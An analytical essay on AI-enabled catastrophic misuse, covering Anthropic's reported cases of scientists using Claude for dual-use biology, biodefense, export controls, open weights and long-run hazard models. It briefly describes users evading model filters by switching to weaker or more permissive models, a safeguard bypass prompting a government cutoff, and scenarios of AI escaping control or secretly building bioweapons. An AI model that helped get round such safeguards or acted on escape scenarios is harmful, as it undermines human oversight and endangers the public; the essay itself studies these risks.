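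By 2026, Anthropic was worried about its models helping experts too. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can't give the same assurance about its current models. It therefore restricted a much wider range of biology questions on its newer models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

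The same publication describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development:

- A platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.
- A researcher used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that their help was mainly clerical.
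- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, which took about an hour.
- Two researchers worked on toxins, one with the stated aim of developing medicines. Toxins don't spread from person to person, so they are less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

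Outsiders can't check these judgments, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the biological agents. Still, the cases suggest that trained scientists with laboratories and state funding want this kind of help. Research on more dangerous viruses could cause a catastrophe by accident, even if their governments never attacked anyone. In the first case, the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban and began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models.

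The monitoring that exposed these users is harder with open-weight models, as CBS News points out, so a lack of similar reports about those models is not reassuring.

### Defenses that work against any pathogen

If vaccines will always come too late for the first months of an attack, people need protection that is already in place and doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen. Esvelt recommends delaying the development and misuse of pandemic agents while building systems that can detect threats reliably and prevent nearly all infections.

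In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down a society. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a deadly and very contagious disease frightens so many people away from work that essential services break down. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before many people fall ill. They argue that rapid vaccines and disposable N95 masks would reliably fail against both.

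That claim may be too strong for less extreme pandemics, but the two scenarios need different defenses. Essential workers in a Wildfire pandemic need protective equipment they trust enough to keep going to work. In a Stealth pandemic, nobody would know to wear it, so detection has to come first.

*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposes to detect such a virus by sequencing the genetic material in water. Analysts would look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common, instead of checking against a list of known threats, so they could notice a pathogen nobody had seen before, including one that attacks crops or livestock. The paper predicted that the system, which did not yet exist, would detect a pathogen within days or weeks of its introduction.

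Each extra week of warning is harder to gain than the last. If infections double every week, a system that is ten times as sensitive detects an outbreak a little over three weeks earlier. Gaining another three weeks takes another tenfold improvement. Even the best warning system needs a response ready to follow it.

Gopal and colleagues recommend better ventilation and germicidal lights, which could prevent infections indoors before anyone detects an outbreak. One option is far-ultraviolet light, which can inactivate microbes in the air but penetrates skin and eyes much less than the ultraviolet light in older germicidal lamps. These systems would work continuously against ordinary colds and influenza too, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came.

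Screening DNA orders would act earlier, by making it harder to build a weapon. Companies that make DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and confirm who the customer is. But a determined attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. If 90% of companies screen, the hazard may fall by much less than 90%, and most of the benefit may come from getting the last few companies to screen too.

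### Could these defenses stop every attack?

Replication helps attackers, but it also means that defenders don't have to prevent every infection. Epidemiologists use the letter R for the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Barriers that block a share b of infections reduce R to R × (1 − b), so the outbreak dies out when

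b > 1 − 1/R.

For a disease with an R of 3, the barriers have to block more than two-thirds of infections. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R commonly estimated at 12 to 18 in an unprotected population. At an R of 15, the barriers would have to block more than 93% of infections. Three independent barriers that each blocked 60% would be just enough, because together they would block 93.6%.

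When R is below 1, each initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, including itself. If the barriers lower R to 0.5, a release that infects 100 people leads to about 200 infections in total. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defense, by contrast, the damage from a large attack can grow without limit even if only 1% of the missiles get through.

So defenders could in principle cover every route by which an infection spreads, even if they could never develop a vaccine for every possible pathogen. If barriers kept R well below 1 for nearly any pathogen, most attacks would cause only small outbreaks. The success rate s would be close to zero, so a growing number of attackers would be much less dangerous.

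Real barriers may not work this well, for several reasons. People infect one another at home, where few will wear protective equipment. Barriers may also fail together, for instance if people stop maintaining both their ventilation and their equipment after some years without a major outbreak. Clean air does little against diseases that spread through insects, food or water. A toxin, or a pathogen that doesn't spread from person to person, can still harm everyone it reaches directly.

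### The risk from late or uneven protection

The world is far from having such barriers. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society more resilient to AI risks as uneven and "largely untested", with little concrete evidence that most measures work in this context. Industry-linked initiatives have announced tens of millions of dollars for such efforts, or about a cent per person worldwide. Governments spend more on public health, but equipping the world's buildings or its essential workers would be a much larger project.

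Partial coverage could leave enough people exposed for a catastrophe. Suppose barriers protect three-quarters of humanity, but a disease with an R of 3 spreads freely among the other two billion people. In a standard epidemic model, it infects about 94% of them. If it kills 2% of those infected, about 38 million people die. Changes in people's behavior would probably reduce that number, but the poor countries with the least protection might also have the fewest hospitals.

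The next table compares late defenses with uneven ones. It uses the earlier example of 30,000 capable people and one attempt every 33 years, and assumes that one attempt in three would cause a catastrophe without new defenses, so the hazard starts at 1% a year. The hazard falls in a straight line while people build the defenses, which, once complete, stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. All of these numbers are illustrative.

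| New defenses | Risk in the first 100 years | Yearly hazard after that |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | 63% | 1% |
| Complete after 10 years | 6% | 0.01% |
| Complete after 30 years | 15% | 0.01% |
| Finished after 10 years, but a tenth of attempts meet no new defense | 14% | 0.11% |

Over the first century, new defenses that never cover a tenth of attempts leave about as much risk as complete defenses finished 20 years late. In the second century, the risk is about 10% with the incomplete defenses but only 1% with the late ones, because the delay is over and the gap remains. This permanent gap creates a hazard floor. Attackers who look for the gap would raise that floor, because more than a tenth of attempts would then fall outside the new defenses.

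The table also assumes that the number of capable people is constant. If that number kept growing, defenders would have to keep improving the barriers, for example by pushing R further below 1 so that fewer pathogens could overcome them.

Biological defenses work whatever the source of the pathogen, which gives them an advantage over defenses against a particular attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that escapes control, hacks robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Clean air and protective equipment would make that plan harder, and they would also limit a laboratory accident or a natural pandemic.

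## How much can restricting access achieve, and for how long?

Defenses against engineered pathogens could take decades to build, and clearing the backlog of repairs to open-source software could take years. In the meantime, restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities could hold down N, the number of capable actors. Some people want restrictions only to buy that time, while others want them to last as long as the danger does. A restriction that fails after two years can still be very useful if two years was enough time to prepare, but not if the plan was to rely on it permanently.

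### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner proposes treating the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that the world is not ready to stop them reliably. But she thinks an indefinite effort to keep such AI from spreading would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

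Much of this preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner's examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three points at which such measures can act. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. "Avoidance" makes the attempt harder or less attractive, such as by hiding employees' contact details or threatening punishment. "Defence" makes the attempt less likely to succeed, perhaps by training employees to recognize such emails. "Remedy" limits the damage if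 it does succeed, for example if the company has already planted false documents among the real ones.

In the hazard formula, avoidance mainly lowers a, each actor's yearly chance of trying. Defense and remedy lower s, the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe. So adaptation can reduce the yearly danger even after a capability has spread.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same framework to people gradually losing control to AI decision-makers, with measures such as audits and limits on automating high-stakes decisions. Toner is less hopeful about that danger. She says people have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

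### How long does the buffer have to be?

Suppose open-weight models match a dangerous capability six months after it first appears, and a defense takes three years to deploy. If work on the defense starts when the capability appears, the world is exposed for two and a half years. More generally, the exposure lasts

D − L − W,

where D is the time needed to deploy the defense, L is the frontier lag and W is any head start that defenders get by forecasting the capability. If the result is zero or less, the buffer is long enough.

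If a new dangerous capability appears every two years, these exposures overlap. If each exposure carries a hazard of 1% a year, the total averages 1.25% a year for as long as new capabilities keep arriving, even though every defense eventually works. The table uses these illustrative numbers and assumes that a finished defense is perfect.

| Preparation | Exposure per capability | Average yearly hazard | Risk over a century |
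|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lag, no warning | 2.5 years | 1.25% | 71% |
| Open release delayed by another year | 1.5 years | 0.75% | 53% |
| Same delay, and defenders start a year early | 6 months | 0.25% | 22% |
| Same delay, and defenders start 18 months early | None | 0% | 0% |

To lengthen the buffer, Toner favors both limited restrictions that delay wide availability and trials that measure how much models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so preparations should begin. The large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear effect on novices. That result makes her warning look early, but defenders need early warnings if their work takes years.

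A buffer helps little if no defense exists or nobody uses the time to prepare. Toner also admits that several threats could arrive at once, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Such a technique would leave no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

### Staged release in 2026

Some developers now create a buffer deliberately by giving defenders first access to models that are good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That buffer lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. In that time defenders found thousands of flaws, but most were not fixed. By November, as far as Anthropic knew, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but that delay can't have helped much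 with the patching.

The US government has also restricted access after a release. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the order came in a private letter and that the apparent trigger was a way around the models' safeguards.

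A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. As of July, only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5.

This episode shows that a government can cut off a closed model within hours, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. But American defenders lost access along with everyone else, while Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in mid-June for anyone to download. National Law Review reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that America's power to "turn off the switch" would harm American AI companies too. If foreign customers respond by moving to open-weight models, a restriction meant to improve control could increase the amount of AI use that nobody can monitor.

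### Why lasting restrictions erode

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. Their plan, as Toner describes it, is to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and build safeguards into the models.

Toner's main objection is that this plan tries to restrict access to a fixed level of capability. The most powerful AI systems at any given time need enormous computing clusters, so there are few of them to watch. But the cost of reproducing what they can do falls quickly, and a terrorist needs only enough capability for a particular attack. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

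Suppose a capability first requires 10,000 chips and the requirement falls threefold a year. It would require about 41 chips after five years and only one after a little more than eight. By then, a rule limited to large data centers would miss nearly everyone with enough chips, so restricting the capability would mean regulating chips in people's homes.

Protecting weights has a different weakness, because it works only if every developer with the capability succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 29 organizations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3, and note that someone leaked Meta's Llama a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. If five developers had a dangerous capability and each had a 20% yearly chance of publishing or losing the weights, the chance that at least one did so would be 67% within a year and 89% within two.

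Safeguards can't substitute for restricting access, because people who have a model's weights can often remove them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that when a model runs on someone's own hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or check what the model is for. It concludes that safeguards based on nuclear verification are no longer enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes nuclear controls as a very costly effort that was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

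Chip controls can still be useful. Bernardi and colleagues think that restricting whichever systems are most advanced may remain feasible for longer than restricting a fixed capability. Toner says that export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many actors build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

That matters most if the main danger is a new system that escapes control. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They expect it to lead to a halt on frontier development until researchers can justify resuming, which could take decades. Falling costs would make a halt that long harder to maintain too, unless it also slowed progress in chips and algorithms. They accept that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits, but still prefer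 it to relying on better defenses, partly because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

### What export controls can still do

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Before publication, the possible chokepoints are the chips used for training, access to the developer's own service, and transfers of the weights. Afterward, the main one is the hardware needed to run the model, and restricting it helps only while the model is too large for ordinary computers.

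In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that controlled the export of some closed models but exempted any model whose weights were already public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The rule therefore did nothing to restrict the models that spread most easily. In ChinaTalk's discussion, the former official Chris McGuire says that the Trump administration is not enforcing the rule's controls, although it used the same kind of power against Anthropic.

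Restricting models at the source may now depend more on China, whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models. In July, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, about possible limits on sending weights abroad. By October, China had proposed new export controls on AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, not that it intends to now.

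If China did stop it, the frontier lag could grow considerably, at least until developers elsewhere caught up. Models that people had already downloaded would remain in use.

Restrictions on publishing weights may also face legal limits in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

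### The case for open weights

The July letter defending open weights, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026) counted 77 a few days later, including Google and OpenAI, and noted that Anthropic was the only major developer of language models that had not signed. By September, according to Lawfare, more than 230 other companies and organizations had signed alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

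The signatories acknowledge that open weights bring distinct risks (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*), but they argue that relying only on closed models creates single points of failure. They warn that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*).

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, for example, would sell more chips to run them. But the argument that restricting access takes tools away from defenders doesn't depend on the signatories' motives, and Hugging Face's experience during the July attack supports it.

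In the earlier model, where new software flaws constantly appear, giving both sides a better search tool doesn't change who finds flaws first. But if only defenders can search ten times faster, the share of flaws that attackers find first falls from half to 9%, and if only attackers can, it rises to 91%. Staged release aims to give defenders the tool first. The signatories worry that careless restrictions will instead give attackers the advantage, because criminals can use foreign open-weight models while law-abiding defenders wait for permission.

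Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models.

These are good objections to a ban by one country, but they are weaker against an agreement covering every leading developer. They are also weaker in biology, because people with access to a better model would still need clean air or a vaccine to protect them.

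Many restrictions also stop short of a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against prohibiting open models, but also against exempting their developers from a duty to reduce risks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise reject a simple choice between open and closed. Most testing of open-weight models would have to happen before publication, because nobody can withdraw a published model that fails a later test.

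### Bostrom's lasting remedies

Bostrom thinks that if a weapon becomes easy to make and no defense exists, secrecy and limits on materials will fail, as they do in his "easy nukes" scenario. He also thinks the threat of punishment won't stop people who are willing to die. But controls could help early on, he thinks, when only specialists can use a new weapon. Screening the staff of certain laboratories might provide a few years to prepare something more lasting.

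His lasting remedy against individuals and small groups is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse.

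Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. For about 8.2 billion people, the total would be around $1.15 trillion a year. He suggests it might even save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Preventive policing inside each country would not be enough, because a single state that refused to adopt it could shelter an attacker. It also would not stop a government that wants to attack. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake. In principle, one dominant superpower could provide it. During the Cold War, governments understood the nuclear danger for decades and still disarmed only in part, which gives little reason to expect states to agree on such governance in time.

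More limited cooperation might be easier. Misuse by non-state actors threatens both the United States and China, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on whether the two governments could work together against it. The essays are by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue.

### Errors, abuse and permanence

Money may be the smallest part of what restricting access requires. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction whatever the penalty. That is at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A system that identified 99% of those 8,000 would miss 80. The world might survive if each of the 80 could destroy a city, but probably not if each could release a pathogen that killed billions. If all 8,000 tried in the same year, keeping the chance that anyone succeeded below 1% would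 require a system that missed no more than about one in 800,000.

False alarms would be far more common than real ones. If there were 8,000 plotters and the system wrongly identified one innocent person in a thousand, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which here would mean 800,000 people. Watching what people do should be more accurate than guessing who is dangerous, but a system that makes billions of judgments a day has many chances to be wrong.

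Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If the wrong people captured it, no rival country would be left to show that people could live differently.

Suppose a weapon creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Worldwide controls cut that to 0.01%, but each year they have a 0.1% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. The combined danger is about 0.11% a year, which lowers the risk over a century from 63% to about 10%. Over a thousand years, however, the risk is about 67%, and most of it comes from the controls. This comparison may still understate the harm from the controls, because a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, while the world might recover from the attacks they prevent. If the controls collapsed in a war or a revolution,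 the original 1% hazard would return at once, because people would still know how to make the weapon.

The same controls would look much better as a temporary measure. If they ended after 20 years because a reliable defense had arrived, they would have added only about a 2% chance of tyranny. Waiting for a clear threat before building them might be too late, since Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days while construction would take years. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. But he quotes the objection that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting a tool of control, so a government that promised to switch it off after 20 years might not do so.

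## Does the risk decline in the long run?

Temporary controls on access make sense if the danger they hold back will eventually shrink. Several writers argue that it will, because technology, wealth or AI itself will make the world safer. Some of them expect the world to control who has dangerous capabilities, while others expect defenses good enough that proliferation no longer matters. But humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

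### Faster progress and shorter exposure

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have developed the most detailed argument. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, which includes both dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as fast vaccines. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances, the total hazard is

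X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Faster progress means less time at each level, so doubling the speed halves X. Acceleration can still make the next few years more dangerous, because it makes risky technologies arrive sooner.

If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary acceleration. Permanent stagnation rules out survival, because the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might then be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were reset often enough, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

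This model leaves open whether safer technology lies ahead. It also assumes that everything speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this assumption matters. In their counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. The total hazard over time is finite if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, but infinite if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, which makes long-run survival impossible. AI could create this problem if it speeds up attacks but not vaccine production or building repairs.

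### Safety as a luxury

A second model adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. People could consume A but actually consume only a share x of it, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology therefore doubles the hazard, and giving up half of potential consumption cuts it to a quarter.

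While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries develop.

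How fast the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If C is consumption, an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ). When γ is 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35% of what it was.

At the optimum, the loss from giving up another 1% of consumption equals the benefit. The loss is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the benefit is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the value of the future levels off as people get richer, so the hazard falls in proportion to C^(1−γ). With γ at 1.5, each doubling of consumption lowers the hazard by about 29%.

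| Value of γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at a level above zero | Zero |

If γ is below 1, the yearly hazard never falls below some positive level, even with unlimited growth and a planner who makes no mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, based on macroeconomics.

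Their simulation assumes 2% growth and a hazard of 0.1% a year today. The hazard rises for about 25 more years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. In the long run the hazard falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes after the peak. People also sacrifice a growing share of their potential consumption. At the model's long-run rates, after the hazard had declined for 200 years, people would consume about a tenth of what they could, though they would still be about five times richer than when the decline began.

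A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent slowdown in growth can matter much more. With these parameters, if technology grew only as a power of time, it would have to grow faster than t⁵ for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever.

All of this requires β to be larger than α, which means that a richer world can always lower the hazard without consuming less than before. If β is smaller, the world can avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count as destroying civilization.

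### Can the planner reach everyone?

Proliferation makes it less plausible that a planner controls the hazard. A growing number of capable actors could be one reason technology raises the hazard, but the model applies one policy to all of them, and in practice someone who runs an open-weight AI model on a private computer can ignore a ban.

Suppose a twentieth of today's 0.1% yearly hazard comes from people whom no policy can affect. If that portion stayed at 0.005% a year, it would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the risk over the next century, but it would eventually make catastrophe certain. If it grew 2% a year along with technology, it would equal today's entire hazard after about 150 years.

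The argument is much stronger if wealth buys defenses that work against any attacker, such as clean indoor air. The hazard could then fall even as the number of capable actors kept growing. So the model's optimistic conclusion depends more on whether people can buy protection from those who break the rules than on how much they will pay for safety.

Rivalry is another problem. A company or country that takes a risk bears only part of the harm, and getting richer would not remove the resulting incentive to take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI developers. In the model, a race to very advanced AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research, chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff, would stretch development to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption,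 but the comparison shows that actors who value their own survival can still take far more risk than they would choose together.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, and they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that actual policy is far from optimal. They also say that the model is no argument against regulation, since growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

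Their result is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technologies (transition risk) instead of living with existing ones (state risk). If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never developing it does. The December 2025 version of the paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be limited, but it stays above zero if there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this rate "may easily be high". An AI pause could still reduce the total risk if development was faster than the safest rate, or if the pause gave defenses time to catch up.

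### When the hazard grows with the economy

People can't use wealth to make themselves safer if they have lost control of the decisions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that once AI can do every economically valuable task better than people, competition will push people to hand over decisions to it, and that the handover will be irreversible.

In their best scenario, the AI shares humanity's goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. In other scenarios, the AI's goals conflict with humanity's, and people might die out immediately, or later, once the AI learns something new or gains a new capability. Extinction could also come from a random event after the risk had been "quietly mounting in the background". In one version, the hazard rises with consumption.

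Fast growth would make a link between economic output and risk much more dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to output and starts at 0.01%. The cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 250 years if output grows by 2% a year, but after 33 years if it grows by 25% a year.

Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and, if that risk couldn't be cut to zero, might choose not to build the AI at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth relies on the same fact about people, although the two results seem to conflict. If extra consumption loses value quickly, a rich society will pay more for safety and gain little from risking its survival to become far richer. The two papers disagree mainly about whether people can still adjust the risk after the technology arrives.

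Proliferation hardly matters in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, because they expect one AI may eventually dominate the others. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk from AI is greater than their analysis suggests.

The danger could also grow faster than spending can contain it. Aschenbrenner announced his first draft in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), which said that the hazard rises and then falls "with moderate parameters". An early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper also examined cases in which risk rises very rapidly as the economy grows. So the Kuznets curve is one possible outcome, and whether it occurs depends on how much defense costs.

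### Reasons for an eventual end to the danger

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Carl Shulman gives several concrete reasons to expect the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long:

- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization could protect people from engineered diseases.
- Countries outside a nuclear war could have the technology to survive its effects on the climate.
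- Local production could let industry regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth.
- Aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what people intend, could block dangerous AI systems.
- AI could enforce agreements, such as a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for as long as people wanted them.

Most of these defenses would work even if dangerous capabilities spread to everyone. They would also address some of the reasons to expect a hazard floor. Local production, for example, would reduce the dependence on shared suppliers that worries Manheim. But enforcing a ban is a form of control, and it has to reach anyone who could build the weapon.

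Shulman's argument is also stronger for existential catastrophes than for recoverable ones. A settlement on Mars could keep humanity alive after a plague on Earth but would not save the people who caught it. The yearly existential risk could therefore fall to almost nothing while the yearly chance of a disaster that killed tens of millions stayed well above zero.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a plan for building such defenses in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His strategy, called "d/acc" or defensive acceleration, is to develop protective technologies faster than harmful ones. It covers protection from disease, physical resilience, computer security and ways to resist false information. He prefers defenses that don't require a central authority to decide who is trustworthy, because that authority could become dangerous itself.

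This approach accepts that many people will have powerful technology and aims to lower the success rate of attacks enough to compensate. It therefore avoids the main weakness of permanent access controls. But it needs an affordable defense against every serious kind of attack, and people have to keep all of those defenses working.

Another difficulty is that very advanced AI might arrive within a few years, before the defenses are ready, as Buterin acknowledges in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He suggests making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. If that isn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This would require most of the relevant hardware to still be in places where governments can control it. The strategy therefore relies on limiting proliferation for a short time, even though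 it is meant to work without such limits in the long run.

### Aligned AI as a standing defender

Later in 2025, Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI system secretly develops biological weapons and kills almost everyone. He objected that it gives attackers extraordinary technology while defenders keep roughly what they have now. If one AI could cover the countryside with factories within a few years, another could presumably install air filters and sensors in the world's buildings.

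The basic case for aligned AI as a permanent defense is that any advance that made attackers more capable would also be available to defenders. Their AI systems could use it to search for possible attacks and to design and build countermeasures, without waiting for scarce human experts. If trustworthy people controlled most of the world's computing power, they could also use far more AI than any terrorist group could.

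The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 post *Handling destructive technology* separates the wider problem of destructive technology from the problem of keeping AI systems under human control. An AI that does what its user wants is no protection if the user wants to attack a city, so aligning AI doesn't by itself remove the danger from other destructive technologies. Aligned AI could help people develop defenses and reach agreements, but only if they use it for that.

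The standing defender can work while proliferation continues only if defenders keep a large enough advantage in computing power and physical resources, and if no attack that takes few resources is effective enough to overcome that advantage. A defender with a thousand times more chips than an attacker might find every flaw in a program first, but it would still need factories and access to people's buildings to stop a biological virus. People might refuse that access because they distrust whoever runs the AI or value their privacy.

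The defender must also stay aligned. If a new generation replaces it every year and each replacement has a 0.1% chance of turning against people, the yearly risk can't fall below 0.1%. If the chance instead starts at 1% and halves with each generation, perhaps because each AI checks its successor better than people could, the total risk over all generations is only about 2%. So even without attackers, a very reliable defender could leave a lasting risk if its successors are no more reliable than it is.

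### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad asks for strong evidence that the danger will fall steeply and stay low. The arguments above describe mechanisms that could cause such a fall, but nobody has yet observed the fall itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people had largely asserted the "time of perils" hypothesis without a strong defense, and they present their model as an economic reason to believe it. Thorstad criticized an earlier draft, which tied the danger to consumption, whereas the worry about AI and biology is mostly about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model, in which technology raises the danger directly, survives his criticism.

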